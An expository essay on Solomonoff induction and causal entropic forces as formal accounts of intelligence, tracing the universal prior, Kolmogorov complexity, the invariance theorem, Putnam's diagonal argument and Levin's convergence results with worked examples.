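# Solomonoff Induction and Causal Entropic Forces as Formal Accounts of Intelligence

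## What a formal account of intelligence has to supply

Solomonoff induction and causal entropic forces are two attempts to define intelligent behaviour mathematically. Solomonoff induction grew out of the theory of computation between 1956 and 1964, while causal entropic forces come from a short 2013 physics paper.

In Ray Solomonoff's account, to be intelligent is to predict well. A machine receives a string of symbols recording what has happened so far and has to give odds on the next symbol. Solomonoff's rule considers every computer program that could have produced the string and gives shorter programs more weight. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, held that almost every problem of learning from experience can be put in this form. An IQ-test question about the next number in a series fits directly, and a physicist's search for the law behind a table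 of measurements fits with some recoding.

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, started from thermodynamics instead and treated keeping futures open as the mark of intelligence. They proposed a force that pushes a system toward states from which it can still reach many different futures. In one of their simulations, the force acts on a cart with a pole hanging from it. The cart swings the pole up and balances it, although nothing in the set-up rewards balancing. Their explanation is that the cart can swing the pole from the upright position to any other angle using little energy.

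Solomonoff's theory came early, but by the time Wissner-Gross and Freer proposed causal entropic forces in 2013, the idea of capturing intelligence in an equation was decades old. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) traces the suggestion of a formal test based on complexity theory to the mathematician Gregory Chaitin in 1982. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, of 1998–2000, applied the suggestion using letter puzzles graded by complexity. The sequence "a, d, g, j" (the next letter is m) is rated 9, and "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" (the next is g) is rated 12. W. D. Smith added another formal definition in 2006, and Legg and Hutter published theirs in full a year later. Formal definitions of intelligence therefore already existed, and Wissner-Gross and Freer set out to fill a narrower gap. They wrote that nobody had yet established a formal *physical* relationship between intelligence and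 entropy.

### A definition, a measure, an ideal and a recipe

A formal account of a skill can mean at least four things, which chess can illustrate. A definition states what perfect play is, such as never choosing a move that throws away a win or a draw. A measure ranks players by giving them numbers, as chess ratings do. An ideal is a player who meets the definition by reading every line of play to its end, though nobody can build such a player. A recipe is a program that runs on a real computer and plays well. Having one of these does not give you the others. For example, chess ratings don't explain how to play, and a description of the perfect player doesn't help someone choose a move during a game.

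Solomonoff set out to find a practical method for solving problems and arrived at a theoretical ideal. According to his widow Grace Solomonoff's biography, *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (2026), by about age sixteen he was looking for a general technique for solving all problems, and he filed his notes under "TM", for thinking machine. At the 1956 Dartmouth summer workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, he circulated a memo titled *An Inductive Inference Machine* (Solomonoff, 1956). It describes a machine that looks at correctly worked arithmetic problems on a seven-by-ten grid and then fills in the blanks in new ones. He admitted that the machine could learn only the most elementary arithmetic, but he expected its successors to prove theorems, play good chess and answer questions in English.

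The 1964 theory is far more abstract. It supplies an ideal predictor that no computer can run in full, but it is a theory of induction and does not define intelligence. According to the paper's abstract, the first part presents "few rigorous results".

In the mid-1980s, Solomonoff's *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* proposed trying candidate solutions in roughly increasing order of the time each takes to test divided by its probability of being right. If the right candidate has probability *p* and takes time *t* to generate and test, the search ends in less than 2*t*/*p*. For example, if the right candidate has a one-in-a-thousand probability and takes one second to generate and test, the search takes at most about 33 minutes. Solomonoff warned against taking this as a solution to AI, because the result assumes that the probabilities already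 reflect everything useful about the problem.

Wissner-Gross and Freer offered a "first step" toward a link between intelligence and entropy maximisation, and a "potentially general thermodynamic model of adaptive behavior". They did not claim to have a definition or a finished theory. Such a model is a claim about mechanism, namely that a force of this form, acting on simple physical systems, produces the sort of behaviour that animals show. They also suggested how their work might fill two of the other roles. Their entropy might yield new physical measures of how adaptive a system is, and an agent might estimate the force by sampling imagined futures from a learned model of its world, which would be the start of a recipe.

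Legg and Hutter claimed outright to define intelligence. Their definition also serves as a measure, though they were explicit that it was not a practical test. Neither Solomonoff nor Wissner-Gross and Freer quite claimed to offer a definition, but their ideas are still worth judging as definitions because other people treat them that way. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) considers six candidate definitions and finds the ability to predict the most promising, though incomplete.

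### Five tests

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who taught Solomonoff at the University of Chicago, used the term "explication" for replacing a loose everyday concept with an exact one. He asked that the new concept resemble the old one, be exact, lead to laws or theorems, and be simple, with simplicity mattering least. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) treats Alan Turing's analysis of computation as the model case. Turing gave mathematicians a precise concept that matched their rough notion of a procedure anyone could follow mechanically.

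Chen's example of a failed definition is intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres, which is exact and simple but has nothing to do with intelligence. A definition can still depart somewhat from ordinary usage, as zoologists usefully did when they stopped counting whales as fish. Carnap also thought it made little sense to call an explication right or wrong, since one can only be more satisfactory than another. Five tests are enough to judge how satisfactory each proposal is.

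A formal account of intelligence should cover the clear cases, such as a child learning a language, a crow using a stick to reach food, and a program playing Go. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), a survey by Legg and Hutter, calls for something that applies to "everything from a fly to a machine learning algorithm".

A formal account should also exclude clear non-cases, which is harder. Chen points out that if intelligence is simply predictive ability, then weather and earthquake forecasting systems have it. A printed tide table would have it too. The simplest of Wissner-Gross and Freer's simulations pushes a particle to the middle of a box, which is not obviously intelligent. The general mistake is to treat a necessary condition for adaptive behaviour as a sufficient one. In *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil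 (2026) proved that a controller facing unpredictable disturbances must take in information about them, then constructed controllers with identical information profiles, some of which succeed while others fail.

Both accounts also depend on arbitrary choices. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so Solomonoff's weights do too. Wissner-Gross and Freer's force has two free parameters, a "temperature" that sets its strength and a time horizon, τ, that sets how far ahead the possible futures extend. These choices are harmless if changing them doesn't change the verdicts. If changing them reverses the ranking of two agents, the ranking depends partly on whoever made the choice. Legg and Hutter concede that this can happen with their own measure, though they expect the effect to be minor for highly capable agents.

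A formal account of intelligence has to explain where goals come from, because accurate prediction does not by itself determine which action to take. Chen imagines two people who predict rain equally well, only one of whom takes an umbrella. The Foresight Institute's *Ray Solomonoff 1926 2009* makes the same point about building AI: an AI with a good predictor can work out what each possible action would lead to, but it still needs a way to choose the most desirable outcome. Legg and Hutter objected to tests made up of set questions because success in the real world takes "more than an insightful spectator". Chen therefore defines intelligence as predicting accurately *and* benefiting from the prediction, which leaves open what counts as a benefit. Wissner-Gross and Freer do have an answer, since their systems need no goal beyond keeping futures open. It is unclear whether this is a good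 answer, because someone who never commits to anything also keeps many futures open.

Some researchers reject the last test, respect for the limits of computation. The AI researcher Pei Wang includes those limits in his definition of intelligence, which is adapting to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Legg and Hutter reply that such clauses are either superfluous, because every real system has limits, or wrong, because a rat that could learn and solve problems at a human level would not seem *more* intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. They also defend uncomputable definitions by analogy with randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a fixed list of statistical tests, anyone could construct a patterned sequence that passes them all. They argue that it is better to define the concept cleanly and accept that we can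 only test for it imperfectly.

That seems right for definitions, but it doesn't help recipes, which have to run. How much the fifth test matters therefore depends on which of the four kinds of account is being offered. The same is true of goals, because a model of adaptive behaviour has to explain desire and a theory of ideal prediction does not.

### Entropy in bits and in physics

Both proposals rest on ways of weighing possibilities, and the word "entropy" covers two of them. Claude Shannon's version, from 1948, measures information. An event of probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so unlikely events carry more. The entropy of a source is the average over its possible events:

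H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

With a fair coin, each side has probability ½ and carries one bit, so the entropy is one bit per toss. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads carries 0.15 bits and tails 3.32, and the average is 0.47 bits per toss. A record of a thousand fair tosses therefore needs about 1,000 binary digits, while a good code can store a thousand tosses of the biased coin in about 470. This link between probability and storage space interested Solomonoff as a young man, according to Grace Solomonoff. If he could find out how far a body of data can be compressed, he could work back to its probability.

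In physics, entropy measures how many microstates a macrostate has. A microstate is the exact condition of every particle, and a macrostate is a coarse description that many microstates share. If a box holds four gas molecules and we record only how many are in the left half, "all four on the left" has one arrangement and "two on each side" has six. With a hundred molecules, the even split has about 10²⁹ arrangements and "all on the left" still has one, which is why gas spreads out and stays spread out. If all *W* microstates of a macrostate are equally likely, its entropy is S = *k* ln *W*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. If their probabilities *p* differ, S = −*k* Σ *p* ln *p*, which is Shannon's formula in different units.

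Differences in entropy can act like a force. A long chain molecule can lie crumpled in vastly more ways than it can lie stretched out, so random thermal motion draws its ends together. A stretched rubber band pulls back largely for this reason. The force, F = T∇S, points in the direction in which the entropy S rises fastest, and its strength grows with the temperature T. Wissner-Gross and Freer kept this equation but calculated the entropy over whole future paths instead of present arrangements.

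### Induction and Bayes' rule

Shannon's formula requires the probabilities as an input. Someone who finds a strange coin in the street does not know them and has to predict future tosses from a record of past ones, which is induction. Grace Solomonoff gives the example of a household robot. If you ask it sixty times to cook dinner and it sits there every time, you conclude that it will probably sit there the next time too.

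The problem of induction, which goes back to David Hume in the eighteenth century, is that past observations don't logically determine what comes next. The sequence 0101010101 fits both the rule "keep alternating", which predicts a 0 next, and the rule "alternate for ten digits, then print 1 forever", which predicts a 1. The past success of simple rules doesn't justify choosing the first, because expecting that success to continue is also induction.

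Bayes' rule shows how to revise an existing belief. Each hypothesis starts with a probability, called its prior. You multiply each prior by the probability that the hypothesis gives to the data, then rescale the results so that they add up to one. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a coin has two heads and a 99% chance that it is fair. Five heads in a row are certain with the two-headed coin and have probability 1/32 with the fair one, so the chance that the coin has two heads rises to about 24%. After ten heads it is 91%. Someone who started at 50% would have reached 97% after five heads, and someone who started at zero would stay there after any number of heads.

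So predictions depend heavily on the prior, and Bayes' rule doesn't specify how to choose it. According to *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026), Bayesians usually hold that a prior expresses assumptions that nobody can justify in any absolute sense. These assumptions suit some circumstances and fail in others, so no prior is universal. Similarly, the "no free lunch" principle in machine learning holds that every learning method that succeeds in some situations fails in others. Solomonoff's theory is meant to provide a single prior for every prediction problem, which the usual Bayesian view rules out.

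### Universal machines and the halting problem

Solomonoff wanted a single prior over every hypothesis that anyone could state precisely, so he needed a list of those hypotheses. Turing had in effect supplied one in 1936 when he described Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite table of rules that determine each step. A universal Turing machine reads a description of any other Turing machine from its tape and imitates it, much as a laptop runs different software. Any precise rule for producing a string of symbols can therefore be written as a program for one universal machine, and every program has a length that we can measure. Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, two of the founders of AI, introduced Solomonoff to these machines in the 1950s.

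Some programs on the list print an answer and stop, others run forever, and no general method can tell which are which. If a program H could always tell correctly, we could use it to build a program D that takes the text of any program and runs H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. D then does the opposite of what H outputs, looping forever if the output is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever". When D is given its own text, H's output about D is therefore wrong in either case, so H cannot exist.

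No general procedure can determine whether any given program will eventually stop, a limit known as the halting problem. Running a program can show that it stops, but a program still running after a year might stop in the next second or never, and waiting longer may not settle which. So if a rule adds up contributions from all programs, nobody can be sure that every term has been counted.

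## 1956–1964: Solomonoff's rule for predicting any sequence

Solomonoff's rule adds up contributions from all programs, but he reached it through his early idea of inferring a string's probability from its compressed size. The idea was flawed because a suitable definition can compress any string to one bit. For example, we could define "1" to mean the complete works of Shakespeare. Grace Solomonoff quotes him as calling this "a clearly inappropriate solution". To get further, he needed a description language that nobody could tailor to a particular string in advance.

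Carnap had met the same obstacle. He wanted to derive probabilities from the logical structure of a language, and at one stage he tried to work out how to describe the entire universe as one long string of digits, but he could not settle which language to use. Solomonoff kept the idea of a single long string. *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926–2009* (Gács and Vitányi, 2011) describes his eventual theory as an attempt to overcome the shortcomings of Carnap's.

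### Learning from worked examples

Solomonoff left Chicago with a master's degree in physics and spent most of the 1950s in half-time jobs in the electronics industry. In March 1956 he sent in an outline of the work on thinking machines he planned for the Dartmouth workshop. It began with the question "What is probability?" Grace Solomonoff reports in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956* that only he, Minsky and McCarthy stayed for all eight weeks. He wrote 175 pages on induction there.

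The memo Solomonoff circulated that August shows how he understood learning at the time. His machine learns from batches of arithmetic examples. In one batch, an equals sign precedes a row of binary digits, and the same digits are repeated below. In another, the sign is ∼ and every digit in the lower row is flipped. The machine looks for small patterns that it can use for prediction, such as an equals sign with a 1 to its right and another 1 below that 1. If the lower 1 is missing from a new problem, the machine uses the pattern to fill it in. It scores each pattern by how useful it has been so far and combines the successful ones into larger patterns, which it then tests.

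He believed that people learn in much the same way. Someone faced with a harder problem first tries the methods that worked on easier ones and, if those fail, combines them into new methods. He also saw science as a search for categories that predict well, as "cloudy weather" predicts "rainy weather". These views tied prediction to intelligence, since filling in a blank digit, choosing a method for a new problem and finding a law of nature all involve guessing an unseen part of something from the parts already seen.

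Most of the others at Dartmouth were interested in programs that used deduction, such as Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's theorem prover, Logic Theorist. Solomonoff thought a learning machine had to work with probabilities, because one that didn't could "be seriously disturbed forever by one ill-conceived example". McCarthy disagreed with him about probability but gave him a useful hint. McCarthy had argued in a talk that every well-defined mathematical problem amounts to finding an input that makes a given machine produce a given output. Solomonoff asked what that had to do with continuing a long sequence of symbols that describes events in the real world.

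McCarthy came back the next day with a thought experiment. Suppose you open a door in an old house and find a computer printing your sequence. If it has printed the last symbol you know and is about to print another, wouldn't you bet that the next one will be right? Solomonoff wrote in his notes that the idea might work. It still needed a way to choose between programs, since many different programs could have printed the same symbols but would print different ones next. According to Gács and Vitányi, the participants took the discussion no further.

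The memo's machine depended entirely on its usefulness scores. Solomonoff later noted on his copy of the memo that the model had some very important difficulties, and in 1980 he added that they seemed to come from how it calculated those scores.

### Grammars with probabilities

The next idea came from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who presented a paper at MIT in September 1956 that treated a grammar as a finite set of rules for generating all the sentences of a language. For example, the two short rules "start with 01" and "put a 0 in front and a 1 behind" can generate 01, 0011, 000111 and so on without end.

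In Chomsky's scheme, a string is either a sentence or not. Solomonoff attached probabilities to the grammar's rules, which Grace Solomonoff regards as the breakthrough he needed. For example, if we toss a coin at each stage to decide whether to stop or add another pair of symbols, 01 has probability 1/2, 0011 has 1/4 and 000111 has 1/8. Given some sample sentences, we can then use Bayes' rule to compare grammars.

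Comparing grammars requires a prior for each one. Without a prior, a grammar that just lists the observed sentences would tend to score highest because it gives them a high probability, even though it predicts no new sentences. In a 1959 report, summarised in his *Abstracts of Selected Publications of Ray Solomonoff*, Solomonoff linked a language's prior probability to its complexity.

By then Solomonoff was free to work on induction full time. Calvin Mooers, who ran a small information-retrieval firm called Zator in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had liked the Dartmouth memo and won a government grant to support what he called "purely speculative thinking". Solomonoff joined in about 1958. Apart from visitors such as Minsky, the research staff consisted of Mooers, his wife, Solomonoff and a secretary.

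### The 1960 report

Grammars of this kind can't express every regularity, but a universal machine can run any precisely stated rule, so Solomonoff replaced the grammar with a program. Zator published his *Preliminary Report on a General Theory of Inductive Inference* in February 1960 and a revised version that November. In the report, he called a binary input a "description" of a string if it makes a general-purpose computer output that string. If the shortest description has N bits, he gave the string a prior probability of 2^(−N). A string whose shortest description has 10 bits has a prior probability of 1 in 1,024, and each additional bit halves that probability.

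The length of that shortest description is now known as the string's Kolmogorov complexity, K. A million 1s have a small K because a very short program can print them, whereas a million random digits have a K of about a million bits because no description is shorter than the digits themselves. Any regularity in the data makes a shorter program possible, so a machine searching for patterns can count a pattern as a success if it shortens the program. This gave Solomonoff the score that the Dartmouth machine had lacked. He later applied the same approach to example pairs such as (1, 1), (7, 49) and (−3, 9), where the machine has to find the rule that turns the first number into the second.

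Gács and Vitányi describe serious faults in the 1960 formula. It depended on which computer you used. Its probabilities were all powers of two, so it could never assign a probability of 1/3. It ignored every description except the shortest. The weights also had an infinite sum, because the 2^n binary inputs of length n, each with weight 2^(−n), contribute 1 for every n. Solomonoff made the sum finite by multiplying the weight by an extra factor, slightly below 1, for every bit of length, but he did not find such fixes very convincing.

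### Building the universal prior

A better choice of machine removes most of these faults. Solomonoff used a version of it in 1964, and Leonid Levin, a student of the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, later gave it a clean definition. The machine reads its program from one tape, works on a second, and writes its output on a third. The input and output tapes move in only one direction, so the machine can't change a symbol once it has output it. If a program makes the machine print 0101, adding more bits to the end of the program may lengthen the output but can't alter those four symbols.

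Each bit on the machine's input tape is set by tossing a fair coin, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The chance that the tape begins with a particular program of ℓ bits is 2^(−ℓ), because each bit has a 1/2 chance of matching. The universal prior of a string x, written M(x), is the chance that the machine's output begins with x.

To calculate M(x), list every program that makes the output begin with x, leaving out any that merely adds bits to the end of another program on the list. No run of coin tosses can begin with two of the remaining programs, so we can add their chances:

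M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

The sum runs over the remaining programs p, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits.

For example, a toy machine might print 0 forever if its input begins with 0, print 010101… forever if it begins with 10, and copy the rest of the input to the output if it begins with 11. Two programs make this machine's output begin with 01. The alternating program 10 has weight 1/4, and 1101, which copies out 01, has weight 1/16, so M(01) = 1/4 + 1/16 = 5/16. Similarly, M(010) = 1/4 + 1/32 = 9/32.

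To make a prediction, divide. The chance that the symbol b comes after x is

M(xb) / M(x)

On the toy machine, the chance of a 0 after 01 is 9/32 divided by 10/32, or 0.9. After 0101 it rises to 33/34, about 0.97, because the copying program needs an extra bit for every symbol it reproduces, while the alternating program never needs more than two bits.

This is Bayes' rule in another form. The copying program behaves like a fair coin when its input is coin tosses, so the toy machine in effect starts with three hypotheses: all 0s (with prior 1/2), strict alternation (1/4) and a fair coin (1/4). The observation 01 rules out the first. Alternation gives 01 probability 1 and the coin gives it 1/4, so the total, weighted by the priors, is 1/4 + 1/16 = 5/16, as before. Sterkenburg emphasizes a theorem that extends this to universal machines. Feeding random bits to such a machine is equivalent to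 taking a weighted average over a very broad class of probabilistic hypotheses, including every one whose probabilities a program can calculate. The rule can therefore learn about biased coins and noisy measurements as well as strict patterns.

A universal machine has infinitely many programs, and the halting problem prevents any computer from completing the sum over them, but a small example shows how the rule works. Suppose the sequence so far is 010101 and only three programs fit it. A 5-bit program and a 10-bit program continue with 0, and a 9-bit program continues with 1. Their weights are 1/32, 1/1,024 and 1/512, or 32, 1 and 2 parts in 1,024. The programs that continue with 0 have 33 of the 35 parts, so the probability that the next symbol is 0 is about 0.94.

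The example assumes that all three programs go on to print another symbol, but some programs print x and then run forever without printing anything more. They count towards M(x) but not towards M(x0) or M(x1), so the chances of a 0 and a 1 can add up to less than one. Mathematicians call such an assignment a semimeasure. This shortfall bothered Solomonoff, who divided by M(x0) + M(x1) instead of M(x) so that the two chances always add up to one. He argued about this for years with Levin and the logician Robert Solovay. Gács and Vitányi find the theory less elegant with his correction, but they see no strong argument against using it for prediction.

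### Why every program counts

In the 1960 report, Solomonoff himself objected to using only the shortest description. If a sequence has several descriptions, he wrote, each should get "some weight". In the three-program example, someone who kept only the 5-bit program would predict a 0 with certainty. If a 1 then appeared, Bayes' rule couldn't update their beliefs, because they had given the 1 probability zero. Someone who kept all three programs would have given the 1 a small probability. Its appearance would eliminate the two programs that predicted 0, leaving the 9-bit program to make the next prediction.

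Several longer programs can also outweigh a shorter one. Two 11-bit programs weigh as much as one 10-bit program, so if the shortest program has 10 bits and predicts a 1, while eight 11-bit programs predict a 0, the odds are four to one in favour of the 0.

Grace Solomonoff connects the rule to two old maxims. Giving short descriptions a high probability corresponds to Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest theory. Giving every description some weight resembles the Greek philosopher Epicurus's principle of keeping all the theories that fit the facts. *Algorithmic Information Theory* lists both maxims as foundations of the theory, along with Bayes' rule and a measure of complexity. Gács and Vitányi identify a third, Laplace's principle of indifference, which gives alternatives equal probabilities when there is no reason to prefer one. Solomonoff's rule applies this principle to programs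 of equal length. Much later, people disputed whether any of this justifies Occam's razor or merely assumes it.

Whether one keeps all the programs or only the shortest matters less than these examples suggest. Kolmogorov and Levin later found that −log₂ M(x) stays close to the length of the shortest program for x, and on some types of machine the two differ by at most a fixed number of bits. Gács and Vitányi conclude that predicting from the shortest explanation is not too different from predicting what "most" explanations predict.

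### Four models and few proofs

Solomonoff published the theory in a journal in 1964, in two parts and in a much less tidy form. Part I presents four models of induction, which he hoped would be "optimum with respect to all other conceivable models", as quoted by Sterkenburg. One adds up the weights for every continuation of a sequence to a certain length, lets that length grow without limit, and keeps the damping factor from 1960. Another feeds random bits to a universal machine. A third combines all the computable ways of assigning probabilities to the next symbol into a single prediction. Gács and Vitányi call the third tentative and overly complex, though Levin later vindicated the idea behind it.

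Solomonoff had no proof that the four models agree. He had strong informal arguments that the last three are equivalent, and thought it likely, but not certain, that the first matches them. He also had not proved that the models predict accurately. *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023) quotes his admission that he had "only heuristic reasoning and several nonrigorous demonstrations". He described one central equation as "likely to be correct or almost correct", and asked that, if it proved meaningless, any repair leave his methods for three sample problems intact. Semenov and his colleagues comment that it is easy to imagine how mathematicians reacted. By 1967 Solomonoff reported that the models were effectively equivalent, "at varying levels of rigor". A full proof that the rule learns came later.

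Part II works through the three sample problems. The first is a sequence of independent tosses of a coin with unknown bias. For this problem, Solomonoff obtained Laplace's rule of succession, which statisticians already knew. If a coin has landed heads h times in n tosses, the rule gives the chance of heads on the next toss as (h + 1)/(n + 2), so after three heads in three tosses the chance is 4/5. The agreement is encouraging because he started from program lengths and made no special assumption about coins, though he needed some approximations.

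Solomonoff needed rougher approximations for the second problem, a type of sequence in which the probability of each symbol depends on what came just before. The third problem, which he had worked on before 1960, was to find the best grammar for a set of strings. He considered his solution the least exact of the three, called it an "admittedly inadequate model", and hoped it would prompt someone to improve it. These small demonstrations on paper show that the rule can give sensible answers in familiar cases, but not how well it would do on something like English text.

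### Changing the reference machine

Solomonoff did prove something about the problem that had troubled him since Chicago, the choice of language. The reference machine is in effect a language for descriptions, and the invariance theorem limits how much the choice of machine can matter. Take any two universal machines, U and V. There is a number c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

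where K_U(x) is the length of the shortest program for x on U and K_V(x) is the length of the shortest on V. The number c depends on the two machines but not on x.

The proof uses a translator program. Since U is universal, it can imitate V, so there is some program r that makes U treat whatever comes next as a program for V. Let p be the shortest program for x on V. Then r followed by p makes U print x. This combined program has length ℓ(r) + K_V(x), and the shortest program for x on U can't be longer than that, so

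K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + ℓ(r)

V can also simulate U using some translator s, so K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + ℓ(s). Setting c to the length of the longer translator proves the theorem.

The universal prior obeys a similar limit. Put r in front of every program that contributes to M on machine V. Each one becomes a program for the same string on U, with its weight multiplied by 2^(−ℓ(r)). Adding them up gives

M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−ℓ(r)) M_V(x)

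*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) gives the modern version of this bound, in which V can be any one-way machine, universal or not.

Someone can build a universal machine that prints Shakespeare's complete works when its program is the single bit 1, but this moves the text from the program into the machine. To imitate that machine, an ordinary one needs a translator that contains the complete works in some form, which makes the theorem's constant c large.

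The theorem is more reassuring when there is more data. If each translator is 1,000 bits long, changing machines alters K by at most 1,000 bits. That is 0.1 per cent for a string whose shortest program has a million bits, but it is far more than enough to overturn any conclusion about 010101. Suppose that on another reference machine the program that continues with a 1 has 4 bits instead of 9, while the other two keep their lengths. Its weight rises from 2 parts to 64, and the chance of a 0 drops from 0.94 to 33/97, or about 0.34.

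In 1960 Solomonoff claimed only to have made it "somewhat plausible" that predictions would be largely independent of the machine, provided that the sequence held enough information. He later added that the extra data need not bear directly on the question. The theorem doesn't prove this independence, because a prediction is a ratio of two values of M, and if each value can change by a large factor, the ratio can change too. Showing that predictions from different machines come to agree on a long sequence requires the convergence theorem of the 1970s, which assumes that a computable process generated the sequence.

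### Kolmogorov, Chaitin and randomness

Kolmogorov came to the same measure of complexity independently. He wrote that he had reached his conclusions in 1963–1964, before he knew of Solomonoff's work. His 1965 paper defines the complexity of an object as the length of the shortest program that generates it, and shows that the choice of programming language changes this length by at most a constant. Semenov and colleagues suggest that Kolmogorov found readers where Solomonoff had not, partly because Kolmogorov was famous and partly because he gave clear definitions and proofs.

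Kolmogorov wanted to measure the information in an individual object and to say what makes it random. Shannon's entropy does neither, since it describes a source of messages and not a single message. By Kolmogorov's measure, a string is random if no program much shorter than the string will print it. Most strings are random in this sense, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Only about one string in a thousand has a program at least 10 bits shorter than itself.

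For typical data the two measures nearly agree. Suppose a coin that lands heads nine times in ten gives 100 tails in a thousand tosses. One description gives the number of tails, which takes about 10 bits, and then the sequence's position in an ordered list of all sequences with 100 tails, which takes about 464. The total is close to Shannon's figure of 470 bits. Semenov and colleagues point out that for most sequences from a biased coin, no description is much shorter than this one.

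Gregory Chaitin was the third to arrive at the idea, and he gave a proper definition at the end of a paper published in 1969. He too used it to define randomness. Solomonoff wanted a prior that could replace the unknown true one in any prediction problem, and complexity was for him only a "side product", in Gács and Vitányi's words. The textbook convention that Grace Solomonoff quotes accordingly names the complexity of a string after Kolmogorov and the universal prior after Solomonoff.

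Few people took up Solomonoff's papers until Kolmogorov began to cite them, even though Zator had sent the 1960 report to every Air Force contractor with even a vague interest in the subject and Minsky had mentioned the findings prominently in a 1961 symposium report. Kolmogorov also told Levin about the papers. Levin found their informal arguments hard to digest and only later appreciated how many ideas they contained.

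## 1963–1978: Proofs that the rule learns and that no computer can run it

In 1963, a year before Solomonoff's journal papers appeared, the philosopher Hilary Putnam published a proof that no computer program can learn every pattern that computer programs can produce. He aimed it at Carnap, whose inductive logic he read as a search for a universal method of learning from experience, but the proof also applies to Solomonoff's rule. In 1978 Solomonoff proved that his rule does learn every such pattern, which, together with Putnam's result, means that the rule cannot be a computer program.

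### Putnam's argument against Carnap

Sterkenburg presents Putnam's argument as a conflict between two demands on a universal method. The method should eventually detect any computable pattern, because Carnap wanted to reconstruct how people reason and people might detect any such pattern. It should also be computable itself, because otherwise it hardly counts as a method.

Putnam's own proof was somewhat involved, but a simpler version works for any computable predictor. At each step, the predictor assigns probabilities to 0 and 1. At least one of these is one half or less, and that bit is added to the sequence. The resulting sequence is computable, since a program can run the predictor at each step and pick the bit. But the predictor never assigns the actual next bit a probability above one half, so it never learns the sequence. This is called a diagonal argument.

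We can defeat Laplace's rule of succession by always writing the bit it rates less likely, or 0 when the two are equally likely. The rule starts at one half each, so we write 0. It then gives another 0 a probability of 2/3, so we write 1. With one of each, the probabilities are equal again and we write 0, after which the rule gives 0 a probability of 3/5 and we write 1. The resulting sequence, 010101…, is easy to continue, but Laplace's rule gives its bits probabilities of 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, and never does better than a coin toss.

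We could repair the rule by adding a special case for alternating bits, but the repaired rule would still be a computable predictor, so some other sequence would defeat it. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) point out in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that the opponent needs only about as much computing time as the predictor. Adding many such opponents to the predictor makes it much slower, and there is still an opponent it can't predict.

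A more ambitious repair combines all the computable predictors at once, each with some weight. This combination does learn every computable pattern. It was one of Solomonoff's four models of 1964, and he noted then that it was not computable. It cannot be computed because no program can list all the computable predictors and nothing else. If one could, another program could calculate the combination, and Putnam's construction would produce a computable pattern that the combination fails to learn.

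### Levin's semimeasures

In work of 1970–1971 that made Solomonoff's theory rigorous, Levin got round this obstacle by including the faulty programs in the list. The reason this helps is easiest to see with programs that turn one whole number into another. Suppose we have a numbered list of such programs, all of which always finish. Let g be the program that takes a number n, runs program n on it and adds one to the result. Then g differs from every program on the list, so the list can't be complete. Now suppose the list includes programs that sometimes run forever. If g is program 7, then running g on 7 means running g on 7 and adding one, which never finishes. The list now allows this, so there is no contradiction and a complete list is possible.

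For prediction, the complete list contains every one-way machine, including those that print a few bits and then stop. Feeding coin tosses to one of these machines gives a semimeasure, whose probabilities can add up to less than one. The universal prior M is a weighted average of all these semimeasures and is itself one of them. Putnam's argument shows that this is impossible for ordinary computable probabilities, because anything that covers that whole class must lie outside it.

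A computer can also approximate M(x) from below. It runs all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and adds a program's weight to the total when the program prints x. The total never falls and gets as close to M(x) as you like, but because of the halting problem, nobody knows how far below M(x) it still is.

Sterkenburg argues that this doesn't get round Putnam's argument, because a prediction is a ratio of two such totals, M(x1) and M(x). The computer's approximations of both totals rise as it runs, so their ratio can go up or down. He gives a short proof that no program can approximate the predictions themselves from below. Suppose one could. We write 1s until the program's lower bound on the probability of another 1 exceeds one half, which must happen eventually because M learns the sequence of all 1s. Then we write a 0, go back to writing 1s until the bound exceeds one half again,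 write another 0, and continue this way forever. The resulting sequence is computable, yet M gives every 0 in it a probability below one half. M would therefore fail to learn this sequence, which contradicts the earlier result that it learns every computable sequence.

A computer can produce a series of guesses at each prediction that eventually settles on the right value. But it can't determine when the guesses have settled, or even whether the latest guess is better than the one before. If we count every method of this kind as legitimate, a version of Putnam's argument shows that no method in this wider class is universal for the class. Sterkenburg finds that the same happens at every further level.

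Anyone using M also has to stop refining a guess at some point and act on it. If a program decides when to stop, the whole system is a computable predictor and Putnam's sequence defeats it. Sterkenburg rejects the defence of M as the best available compromise between the two demands, because he thinks it fails both. He adds that if we drop the demand for computability, the plain combination of computable predictors is simpler and its probabilities add up to one. That is fair, but a program can approximate M(x) from below, which no program can do for the plain combination.

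### The convergence theorem

None of this affects the claim that M learns. Suppose that some computable process, possibly a random one, generates the sequence. Write μ(x) for the probability that its output begins with x, and K(μ) for the length of the shortest program that calculates μ. Levin proved that, for every string x,

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x)

This property is called dominance. Strictly, the right-hand side also contains a constant that depends only on the reference machine. Dominance holds because the universal machine's random input begins with the shortest program for μ with probability 2^(−K(μ)), and the machine then prints x with probability μ(x). Other inputs can only add to M(x).

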